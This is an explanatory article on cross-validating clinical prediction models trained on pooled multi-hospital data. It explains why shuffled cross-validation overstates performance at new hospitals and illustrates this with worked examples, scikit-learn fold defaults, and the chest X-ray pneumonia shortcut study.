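# Cross-validation of clinical prediction models on data from several hospitals: what it shows about new hospitals

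## What do cross-validation and generalisation mean for a hospital prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. Research teams often train such models on pooled records from several hospitals and then check them by cross-validation, which means training on part of the records and testing on the rest, in rotation. In an invented but typical example, a team pools the records of 1,000 patients from each of six hospitals and trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five-fold cross-validation gives an AUC (a score for how well the model ranks patients by risk) of 0.90 ± 0.01, and the team concludes that "the model is stable and generalises". Doctors at a seventh hospital would like to know whether this conclusion applies to their patients.

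A hospital prediction model uses predictors such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and perhaps a scan to produce a single probability. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, describe the model as an equation that converts the predictors into that probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a condition is present now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that something will happen within a stated time, such as death within 28 days. The equation can be a short regression with one weight per predictor or a large neural network, and the logic of testing is the same for both. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. Very few prediction models of any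 kind reach routine use, which they attribute largely to the lack of a fair test in the right patients.

### AUC and calibration

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The name is short for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number, and medical papers also call it the c statistic. For example, a model might give risks of 40% and 15% to two patients who turn out to have sepsis, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three who don't. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and one without. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, but it gives one patient with sepsis a risk of 15% and one without sepsis a risk of 30%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

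Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, about 10 of them should have sepsis. If 20 do, the model understates the risk in that group by half, even if it ranks patients well by risk.

A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the risks. If the five risks above were all divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest risk would be 0.4%, and nobody would treat a patient based on that. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, ADNEX ranked risks very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

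Miscalibration changes who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. The invented sepsis report gives no calibration figure, which is also realistic, since systematic reviews find that researchers assess calibration far less often than ranking.

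### k-fold cross-validation, step by step

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k equal parts, called folds. With the 6,000 patients and k = 5, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Shuffle the patients, ignoring which hospital each came from, and deal them into five folds of 1,200.
2. Train a model on four of the folds, which hold 4,800 patients.
3. Use that model to predict risks for the 1,200 patients in the remaining fold, and compute the AUC there.
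4. Repeat with a different fold left out each time, until every fold has been the test set once. This yields five models and five AUCs, say 0.89, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91.
5. Average the five AUCs to get 0.90. Their standard deviation, the fold spread, is 0.01, and this is the "± 0.01" in the report.
6. Train once more, with the same recipe, on all 6,000 patients. The team publishes this last model.

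This is shuffled cross-validation, because step 1 mixes patients from all hospitals at random. Analysts usually set k at 5 or 10. Some repeat the procedure with fresh shuffles and average the results, which gives a steadier estimate.

The published model is the sixth one, and it was trained on all 6,000 patients, so none are left to test it on. The AUC of 0.90 comes from the other five models, which Collins and colleagues call "temporary". The team uses them to estimate performance and then discards them. The cross-validated AUC is therefore an indirect estimate of the final model's performance. This estimate relies on the assumption that the same procedure, applied to slightly fewer patients of the same kind, should produce a model of much the same quality.

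That reasoning holds only if the team repeats every step of building the model in each round. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) lists the steps to repeat: filling in missing values, rescaling the predictors, choosing which predictors to keep, and choosing the type of model and its settings. If a team picks its ten best predictors using all 6,000 patients before cross-validating, the test patients have already influenced the model, and its score will be too high. Similarly, if a patient has one admission in the training folds and another in the test fold, the model can score well just because the two records look alike.

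### Overfitting and optimism

Cross-validation is needed because a model's score on its own training data usually overstates how well it will perform on new data. This happens through overfitting, in which the model fits features of the training data that do not recur in new data. With few patients and many predictors, some predictors will correlate with the outcome by chance, and the training procedure cannot distinguish these correlations from real ones.

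Collins and colleagues show how much testing a model on the patients used to build it can exaggerate its performance. They used data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients to build models of death within 28 days from 14 predictors. Four predictors were clinical (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and the other ten were pure noise. A model built on the full data had an AUC of 0.815. The researchers then drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 times, and tested each new model on the same patients used to build it. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. In very large samples the exaggeration almost disappeared.

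Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, call a model's score on its training data "apparent performance". Optimism is apparent performance minus performance on new patients from the same population. A model with an AUC of 0.95 on its training data and 0.85 on such new patients has an optimism of 0.10. Overfitting also damages calibration by making the predicted risks too extreme, so that they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

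Cross-validation deals with optimism by scoring each temporary model only on patients who were not used to train it. Optimism is only the drop in performance between the patients in the dataset and other patients from the same population. Performance can also drop when the model is used at a different hospital, even if the model has no optimism.

### What "generalises" can mean

Applied to the six-hospital model, the word could answer any of these questions:

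- Will the model do as well on other patients from the same six hospitals, treated in the same period?
- Will it do as well on patients in a seventh hospital?
- Will it do as well on patients who arrive some years later?

de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, match questions of this kind to different sorts of test. Internal validation measures performance on patients who were not used for training but come from exactly the same underlying population, and so it addresses only the question about the same hospitals in the same period. k-fold cross-validation is one method. Bootstrapping, which trains models on repeated random draws from the data, is another. External validation uses data from another place, a later time or a different clinical context, such as children instead of adults. What it examines is transportability, a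 model's ability to keep its performance in hospitals or populations not represented in its training data. In the view of de Hond and colleagues, internal validation is necessary for safe clinical use and insufficient for it. It mainly serves the developer, who needs to know that the development process was sound, while clinicians at a new site need evidence about their site.

Researchers often describe a random split of one dataset as external validation. Debray and colleagues class it as a weak and inefficient form of internal validation, since in a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance. Internal validation also cannot detect poor calibration at other hospitals. Because training and test patients come from the same pool, the average predicted risk will match the overall event rate more or less automatically, even if the model predicts twice the true risk at another hospital.

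A model's predicted risks can become less accurate over time, as they can when it is used in a different hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model of death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the growing overprediction.

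### How hospitals differ

Patients in one hospital tend to resemble each other more than they resemble patients elsewhere, partly because they go through the same processes of care. A site effect is any systematic difference between hospitals in patients, measurement, treatment, recording or outcome definition that affects a model's performance.

The most familiar kind is case mix, meaning which patients a hospital admits. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Every model in the study had a higher AUC at the oncology centres. Case mix can change the AUC even when the equation is equally sound at every hospital, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk.

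Measurement devices differ too. The same 2023 article describes a neural network trained to detect hip fractures from X-ray images. On a random test set its AUC was 0.78. When the researchers matched patients with and without a fracture on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and order priority, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill therefore came from the circumstances of the scan. How much came from the scanner itself is unclear, because the second match also included order priority, which reflects a doctor's suspicion rather than the device.

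The way staff record diagnoses as codes varies widely between hospitals. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, had physicians review 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and compared the physicians' findings with the hospitals' diagnosis codes. The share of true sepsis cases that had a sepsis code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across the hospitals. Using these codes as a model's outcomes would mislabel nearly nine in ten true cases at the lowest-scoring hospital as patients without sepsis.

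Treatment policy matters because treatment changes the outcome that the model predicts. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article gives the example of European fertility clinics, which over time came to transfer fewer embryos per treatment and freeze more for later use. This change can worsen the calibration of models that predict the success of IVF. The same problem would arise between two clinics with different transfer policies in the same year.

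Hospitals may also define the outcome differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters under three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The patients and predictions were the same in all three analyses, so the definition alone accounts for the difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest AUC.

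In real hospitals, these effects occur together. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used at hundreds of US hospitals, on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the incidence of sepsis from 2.2% to 7.1%. The researchers suggest that case mix contributed to the differences, since the model did worse at the two systems made up solely of large referral centres, where patients are more complex. They suggest that workflow also contributed, since the model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they get one. The differences remained even though each system had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

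In hospital-held-out cross-validation, each fold is one whole hospital, so the test includes differences between hospitals. Other authors call this design internal-external, leave-one-centre-out or leave-source-out cross-validation.

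## What does shuffled cross-validation estimate when patients come from several hospitals?

Shuffled and hospital-held-out cross-validation usually give different scores, even on the same 6,000 patients with the same modelling procedure. They estimate different quantities, so the difference doesn't mean that one score is wrong. A simple statistical model of where the patients come from shows what those quantities are.

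### A model of patients within hospitals

The usual theory of cross-validation treats all patients as independent draws from one population. Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, replace this with a model that has two levels, which statisticians call a hierarchical model. They write about data "sources" in general, such as the different people in a brain-recording study, but the model fits hospitals directly:

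1. Each hospital k has its own parameters, β_k. These stand for everything that shapes the hospital's data, such as which patients it admits, how it measures them and how it defines the outcome. The β_k of different hospitals are independent draws from one common distribution.
2. Given β_k, the patients of hospital k are independent draws from that hospital's own distribution of predictors x and outcomes y.

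Site effects are differences in β_k between hospitals. If every hospital had the same β_k, the hospitals would be interchangeable, and shuffling patients across folds would not distort the estimate of performance at a new hospital.

The quantity that matters to a seventh hospital is what Geras and Sutton call the out-of-source error. It is the expected loss on a patient from a newly drawn hospital, where "loss" means any measure of how wrong one prediction is, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. In symbols:

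out-of-source error = E[ L( f_D(x), y ) ]

Here D is a dataset from K hospitals, f_D is the model trained on it, L is the loss, and (x, y) is a patient from a hospital that is not in D. The expectation E is an average over many imaginary repetitions. Each repetition draws K hospitals and their patients, trains a model, draws a new hospital's β from the same distribution, and tests the model on a patient from that hospital. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024) call performance on hospitals or other groups missing from the training data "out-of-cluster performance" in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*.

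### The expected value of each estimate

Suppose there are K hospitals with M patients each, and both designs use K folds. For hospital-held-out cross-validation, the argument goes like this:

1. In each round, the model trains on K − 1 hospitals and the test patients all come from the remaining one.
2. All the β_k are independent draws from the same distribution, so the left-out hospital is related to the K − 1 training hospitals exactly as a brand-new hospital would be.
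3. The expected loss in that round is therefore the expected loss on a new hospital, for a model trained on K − 1 hospitals.
4. The same holds in every round, so it also holds for the average over rounds.

For shuffled cross-validation, step 2 fails:

1. In each round, the model trains on M(K − 1) patients, and these come from all K hospitals.
2. Each test patient also comes from one of those K hospitals, and so shares a β_k with some of the training patients.
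3. The expected loss is therefore the expected loss on a new patient from one of the training hospitals.

The number of training patients is the same in both designs. What differs is whether the test patient's hospital contributed to the training data.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove more generally that cross-validation is unbiased when the test fold has the same statistical relation to the training folds as future patients will have to the training data. They use this result to correct a common belief that ordinary cross-validation is always wrong for grouped data. Shuffled cross-validation needs no correction if the model will be used for new patients in the same hospitals under the same conditions, because shuffling reproduces that use, but it is biased if the model will be used in new hospitals.

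### Which way the estimates are wrong

An invented example shows the size and direction of both biases. Suppose six hospitals with 1,000 patients each want to predict length of stay in days. Hospital averages vary around the overall average with a variance of 1, and patients vary around their own hospital's average with a variance of 9. The model is as crude as possible: it predicts the mean of the training patients for everybody. Leaving out terms smaller than 0.002, the expected squared errors are:

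| Situation | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital, model trained on all six | 9 + 1 + 1/6 | 10.17 |
| Hospital-held-out cross-validation | 9 + 1 + 1/5 | 10.20 |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 9 + 1 − 1/6 | 9.83 |

In the top row, the 9 comes from variation between patients, the 1 from the difference between the new hospital's average and the overall average, and the 1/6 from the error in estimating that overall average from only six hospitals. In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, Zhang, Do and Lee (2026) derive the same three parts for linear models in general: variation between patients, variation between centres, and error in estimating the model's coefficients.

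Holding out a hospital leaves only five for training, so the 1/6 becomes 1/5 and the estimate is pessimistic by 0.03. With shuffling, the 1/6 is subtracted instead of added, because a sixth of the training patients come from the test patient's own hospital and pull the prediction towards that hospital's average. The estimate is then optimistic by 0.33, ten times as far off. Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction for linear models gives the same number, since it is twice the covariance between the outcomes of left-out patients and the predictions for them, which here is 2 × 1/6.

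Shuffled cross-validation underestimates this crude model's error in a new hospital, even though the model has no predictors and cannot distinguish between hospitals. Rabinowicz and Rosset stress that the bias comes from how the data arise and not from the algorithm, so a regression that ignores hospitals is also affected. The algorithm does affect the size of the bias, though. If a model could identify each patient's hospital and predict that hospital's average, its shuffled error would fall to about 9, but its error in a new hospital could not fall below 10.

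Shuffled cross-validation also has a small pessimistic bias, because the model in each fold trains on fewer patients than the final model. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, note that using 10 or 20 folds mostly removes this bias. With few patients and nearly identical hospitals, it could outweigh the advantage of testing on familiar hospitals, so shuffled cross-validation is usually, but not always, optimistic about new hospitals. Adding folds does not reduce the optimism. Qiu and colleagues point out that even leaving out one patient at a time gives an over-optimistic estimate, since other patients from the same hospital stay in the training set. When whole hospitals are held out instead, each fold is a hospital, so reducing the pessimistic bias by adding folds requires data from more hospitals.

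Geras and Sutton compared shuffled cross-validation with holding out whole groups on Amazon product reviews, with product categories standing in for hospitals. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews in ten categories of 2,000 reviews each. They repeatedly drew a few categories for training and cross-validation, then tested the model on a category outside that set. Shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error in the new category, and holding out categories overestimated it. With more categories, or more reviews in each, the held-out estimate approached the true error, while the shuffled estimate settled at a different value.

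How optimistic shuffled cross-validation is depends on the data. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, simulated grouped data and compared the two designs using linear models and random forests (a method that averages many decision trees). When all predictors varied freely within groups, shuffling understated the error only slightly with 10 groups, and not noticeably with 50. When one predictor took the same value for everybody in a group, as a hospital's size or type would, shuffling often understated the error considerably. Most earlier studies had found strong optimism, which Hornung and colleagues attributed to features of those datasets, such as having few groups with many observations in each, as pooled hospital records often do.

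### Why more patients don't replace more hospitals

In the length-of-stay example, collecting 10,000 patients per hospital instead of 1,000 would barely change the table, because the fractions 1/6 and 1/5 depend only on the number of hospitals. With 60 hospitals, the optimism of shuffled cross-validation would drop from 0.33 to 0.03.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a formula for how much independent information grouped data contain:

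effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of patients, m is the number per hospital, and ρ is the correlation between patients in the same hospital. In the example, ρ is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the 6,000 patients have an effective sample size of about 60. This means they give an estimate of the overall average about as precise as one from 60 patients at 60 different hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten predictors. When they spread the same total of 200 patients over 40 centres instead of 5, the squared error in new centres fell from 5.90 to 5.21 for a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between centres. The error couldn't go below 5, the sum of the variation between centres and between patients, so spreading the patients more widely removed most of the avoidable error.

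### What "drawn from a common distribution" assumes

The held-out estimate is almost right for a new hospital only if the new hospital's β comes from the same distribution as the other hospitals' β values. This is a strong assumption, because research teams rarely pick hospitals at random. They use hospitals that keep good electronic records, employ researchers and agree to share data.

Suppose all six hospitals are academic centres in one city. Their β_k then come from a narrow distribution, and leaving one out estimates how well the model would do at another academic centre in that city. A rural hospital with different patients and equipment is outside that distribution, and neither design estimates the error there. The held-out estimate could be too high or too low. In the ovarian tumour study, for example, a team with data only from the oncology centres, where AUCs were higher, would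 have been too optimistic about other hospitals, even if it held centres out. Rabinowicz and Rosset say that their theorems don't cover future data with a different overall distribution of predictors and outcomes.

The draws also have to be independent. If three of the six hospitals share a laboratory and a record system, leaving out one of them still leaves data from the same laboratory and record system in the training set. The left-out hospital is then more like the training hospitals than a new one would be, and the estimate is too optimistic.

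The assumption can fail over time even for the training hospitals. Rabinowicz and Rosset describe data collected at one time and used to make predictions for the same groups later, when the group effects have changed. A hospital that has since replaced its scanners or altered its admission policy in effect has a new β, so shuffled cross-validation would underestimate the prediction error for its later patients too.

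Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose unusual hospitals for testing. From 206 hospitals in eICU, an American intensive-care database, they used the 20 whose average length of stay was furthest from the overall average as the test set and the next 10 as the training set. An ordinary linear model had a mean squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, of 0.22 on left-out patients from the training hospitals and 0.56 in the test hospitals. This shows how badly a model can do in unusual hospitals. The researchers call it a stress test and warn against reading it as the average performance across eICU hospitals.

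Even when the assumption holds, we can learn little about the whole distribution from a handful of hospitals. Baygin and colleagues think that three centres provide three valuable experiments in moving a model to a new place, but are too few to describe the population of all possible centres precisely.

### The procedure or the fitted model?

A team wants to know the error of the model it has just fitted. Even with a single hospital, cross-validation might instead estimate the average error of all the models that the same fitting procedure would produce from other datasets of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove that in one setting the cross-validation estimate is closer to this average than to the error of the fitted model.

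They study linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares and scored by squared error. They assume that the data points are independent draws from one population, the linear model is correct, and the noise is normally distributed with the same variance for every data point. Then, once the predictor values are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values), and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this model.

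If a second team had a dataset with the same predictor values but fresh outcomes, its cross-validated error would be as informative about the first team's model as the first team's own cross-validated error. So a team that happens to get an unlucky sample, and a worse model than usual, can't detect this by cross-validating on that sample.

The difference between the average error and the fitted model's error matters more when there are many predictors relative to the number of patients. Bates and colleagues find a clear difference in a simulation with 100 observations and 20 predictors. They also prove that, for linear regression with normally distributed predictors, the correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's true error goes to zero as predictors and observations increase in proportion. When the number of predictors stays fixed and the dataset grows, the average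 error and the fitted model's error become so close that the distinction hardly matters. For logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, they have simulations but no proof. The correlation in those simulations was small, but larger than for linear regression.

The result therefore doesn't justify dismissing cross-validation for a model with 15 predictors and 6,000 patients, and it leaves the question open for a neural network. Some statisticians are also trying to estimate the performance of one specific fitted model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) describes a method that does this by combining the scores from many random splits.

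With several hospitals, the out-of-source error averages over other possible sets of hospitals as well as other patients. A model trained on one particular set of six hospitals may perform better or worse at new hospitals than a model trained on a typical six. Hospital-held-out cross-validation gives a slightly pessimistic estimate of that average, but it doesn't establish how well the team's published model will perform at new hospitals.

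### Large hospitals dominate a patient-weighted average

So far, all hospitals have had the same number of patients, as in Geras and Sutton's analysis. In real datasets, one hospital may contribute most of the records. The average then depends on whether each patient or each hospital counts equally. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions at three hospitals:

| Hospital | Patients | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
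|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| B | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| C | 400 | 120 | 30% |

The patient-weighted error rate is 1,140 out of 10,000, or 11.4%. The hospital-weighted error rate is the unweighted average of 10%, 20% and 30%, which is 20%. If the error rate at hospital C doubled to 60%, the patient-weighted rate would rise to only 12.6%, while the hospital-weighted rate would rise to 30%.

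Shuffled cross-validation gives the patient-weighted average, because about 90% of the patients in each fold come from hospital A. AUC is weighted similarly. If the outcome is equally common at all three hospitals, about 81% of the patient pairs used to calculate a fold's AUC are two patients from hospital A, and fewer than 1 in 500 are two patients from hospital C.

The 11.4% average is the chance of a wrong prediction for the next patient from this pool, and a hospital group that runs all three sites might want it to plan its workload. The 20% average is more relevant to a hospital outside the group, which has no particular reason to resemble A more than C. Zhang and colleagues weight hospitals equally for this purpose. With only three hospitals, the 20% is a rough figure, and the separate error rates are more informative than either average.

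Unequal hospital sizes also complicate the held-out design. When hospital A is left out, the model trains on 1,000 patients, but the final model will train on 10,000. The score for hospital A may then be far too pessimistic, rather than slightly pessimistic as held-out scores are usually described. Rabinowicz and Rosset list very unequal group sizes as one condition under which leaving out whole groups can bias the estimate.

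### What shuffled cross-validation does show

Shuffled cross-validation estimates how well a modelling procedure predicts for new patients from the same mix of hospitals. For the invented sepsis model, the AUC of 0.90 estimates performance for future patients from the same six hospitals, in the same proportions and under the same conditions. If the six hospitals built the model for their own use, this is the estimate they need. Holding hospitals out would instead estimate performance at new hospitals. Hornung and colleagues recommend shuffling in this case, and Baygin and colleagues accept a mixed-site split when a model will serve the same mix of established sites.

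Even this claim holds only if no information about the test patients leaks into training. Information leaks when a team uses all the patients' data to choose predictors before cross-validating. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, with 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 pure-noise predictors, choosing predictors this way gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Choosing them separately within each training set gives 51.7%, close to chance.

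## How does random shuffling hide differences between hospitals?

Shuffled cross-validation can give a high average AUC that varies little between folds even when the model works well in some training hospitals and badly in others. One reason is that shuffling gives every fold about the same mix of hospitals. A model can also score well by recognising which hospital a patient is in, or because records of the same patient end up in both the training and test folds.

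### Every fold has the same mix of hospitals

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 patients from each of five hospitals, and the model's AUC within each hospital is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. If each hospital is a fold, these are the five fold scores (ignoring the small changes to the model from leaving a hospital out). Their average is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.08, which shows that the model does much worse at some hospitals than at others.

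If the team shuffles the patients first, each fold receives about 200 patients from every hospital. All five folds are random draws from the same pool, so they have the same expected score. Each hospital, from the weakest to the strongest, affects all five scores by about the same amount.

The mix of hospitals is nearly the same in every fold. The number of patients from any one hospital averages 200 per fold, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the score were a plain average over patients, such as the share of correct predictions, and ranged from 0.90 to 0.70 across hospitals as above, these imbalances would give a standard deviation between folds of only 0.002. The rest of the variation between folds is sampling noise. A model that scored 0.80 at every hospital would produce almost the same shuffled result. In the ECG data of Leinonen and colleagues, scores likewise varied little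 between shuffled folds and more between held-out sources.

Many teams also stratify the folds, giving each the same proportion of patients with the outcome, which makes the folds even more alike. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, warns that stratification can artificially shrink the spread of scores.

### When the file is sorted by hospital

Analysts often pool data by joining one file per hospital end to end. KFold, the standard scikit-learn tool for making folds, cuts the data into consecutive blocks without shuffling by default, according to its reference page. The same default applies when an analyst specifies only the number of folds, according to the user guide. The library's function for a single split into training and test data does shuffle.

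With five hospitals of 1,000 patients and five folds, each block contains exactly one hospital's patients. The team has accidentally done hospital-held-out cross-validation and gets the standard deviation of 0.08. With six such hospitals and five folds, the blocks of 1,200 patients would only roughly match individual hospitals, but the scores would still vary with the hospitals.

An analyst who finds these scores suspiciously uneven may turn on shuffling. Their standard deviation might drop to 0.01, and their average would probably rise. The model has not improved, because the team trains the final version on all 5,000 patients either way.

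This mistake is easy to make because shuffling is often appropriate. If a file lists all the patients with the outcome first, unshuffled folds may contain only patients with the outcome or only patients without it, which leaves the AUC undefined. The user guide says that shuffling may be essential in such cases but can inflate the score when records are not independent.

Inria's *Sample grouping*, a teaching example from the French computer science institute, shows the effect on real data. The dataset has 1,797 images of handwritten digits by 13 people, stored writer by writer, so the writers play the part of hospitals. The same kind of model gave these results:

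| How the folds were made | Accuracy ± fold spread |
|---|---|
| Consecutive blocks, no shuffling | 0.931 ± 0.027 |
| Shuffled | 0.968 ± 0.009 |
| Whole writers held out | 0.929 ± 0.014 |

Shuffling cut the spread in accuracy between folds by two-thirds and lowered the estimated error rate from 6.9% to 3.2%. The best estimate for a new writer is still about 7%. Even the spread of 0.014 without shuffling understates how much accuracy varies between writers, because each of the five folds averages over two or three of them.

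The last row of the table comes from GroupKFold, a scikit-learn tool that takes a group label for every record and puts all records with the same label in the same test fold. KFold ignores such labels. According to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* page, the default is five folds, so two of six hospitals would share a fold. LeaveOneGroupOut makes one fold per hospital. Since version 1.6, GroupKFold can also shuffle the order of the groups, but it still keeps each hospital's records together.

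The group label must identify the hospital. Grouping by patient number keeps each patient's records together but still mixes hospitals across the training and test sets. The term "grouped cross-validation" may refer to either method, so readers need to check what the groups were in each paper.

### A model that knows only the hospital

Shuffling can also raise the average score, because the score can include a model's ability to tell hospitals apart. Two versions of the AUC help explain this. The pooled AUC uses every pair of one patient with the outcome and one without, including pairs from different hospitals. The within-hospital AUC uses only pairs from the same hospital. It gives one value per hospital, and analysts often report the average as well.

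Suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each. The outcome occurs in 30% of patients at A and 5% at B. A model uses only the patient's hospital, and predicts 30% for everybody at A and 5% for everybody at B. A tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Pairs | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 950 = 285,000 | 285,000 |
| B | A | 50 × 700 = 35,000 | 0 |
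| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 105,000 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | 23,750 |
| Total | | 577,500 | 413,750 |

The pooled AUC is 413,750 / 577,500, or 0.72. The within-hospital AUC is 0.5 at both hospitals, because all patients at a hospital get the same prediction. The model cannot help a doctor at hospital A decide which patients to see first. It is also useless at a third hospital, because it has no event rate for that hospital and no way to rank the patients there.

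Shuffled cross-validation would give an AUC of about 0.72 in every fold, since every training set contains patients from both hospitals. The model would also look well calibrated in these folds, because its predicted risks would match the actual outcome rates of 30% at A and 5% at B. If the team instead trained the model on A and tested it on B, the AUC would be 0.5 and the predicted risks would be six times too high.

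The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUC for pairs from different hospitals and the AUC for pairs from the same hospital. Here, 55.4% of pairs come from different hospitals, and the model ranks 89.1% of them correctly:

0.554 × 0.891 + 0.446 × 0.5 = 0.72

Pairs of patients from different hospitals get more weight in the pooled AUC as the number of hospitals grows. With six hospitals of equal size and equal event rates, they make up five-sixths of all pairs, so the pooled AUC depends mostly on comparisons that a doctor working in a single hospital never makes.

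A model with real predictors can gain in the same way. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (Wynants, Kent and colleagues, 2019) simulated 500 centres with 1,000 patients each, one predictor and very large differences in event rates between centres. A regression that ignored the centres had an AUC of 0.67, and one that gave each centre its own baseline risk had an AUC of 0.79. Both models rank patients within a centre by the same predictor, so their within-centre AUCs are identical and the whole gain of 0.12 comes from comparing patients in different centres.

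### Shortcuts in X-rays and tissue slides

A model can identify the hospital even if the data have no column for it, and can then use the hospital as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a well-known medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did.

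On new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, the network had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network had an AUC of 0.815.

The network ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within each of its training hospitals. The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore mostly reflects a pooled AUC that overstated how well it ranked patients within either training hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 images there had a pneumonia label.

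Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each place and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two places. The second column below shows the results of the hospital-only calculation from the previous section, using the rates in these datasets.

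| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Network's pooled AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the pooled AUC was close to the AUC in Indiana. When they differed, the pooled AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. This suggests that the shortcut also made the network worse at detecting pneumonia, perhaps because the network could predict well without learning as much about what pneumonia looks like. Each Indiana AUC is uncertain by about ±0.09, so the size of this harm is unclear.

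A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have removed all the clues. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

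Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A network that recognises Mount Sinai's images is therefore partly predicting how they were labelled.

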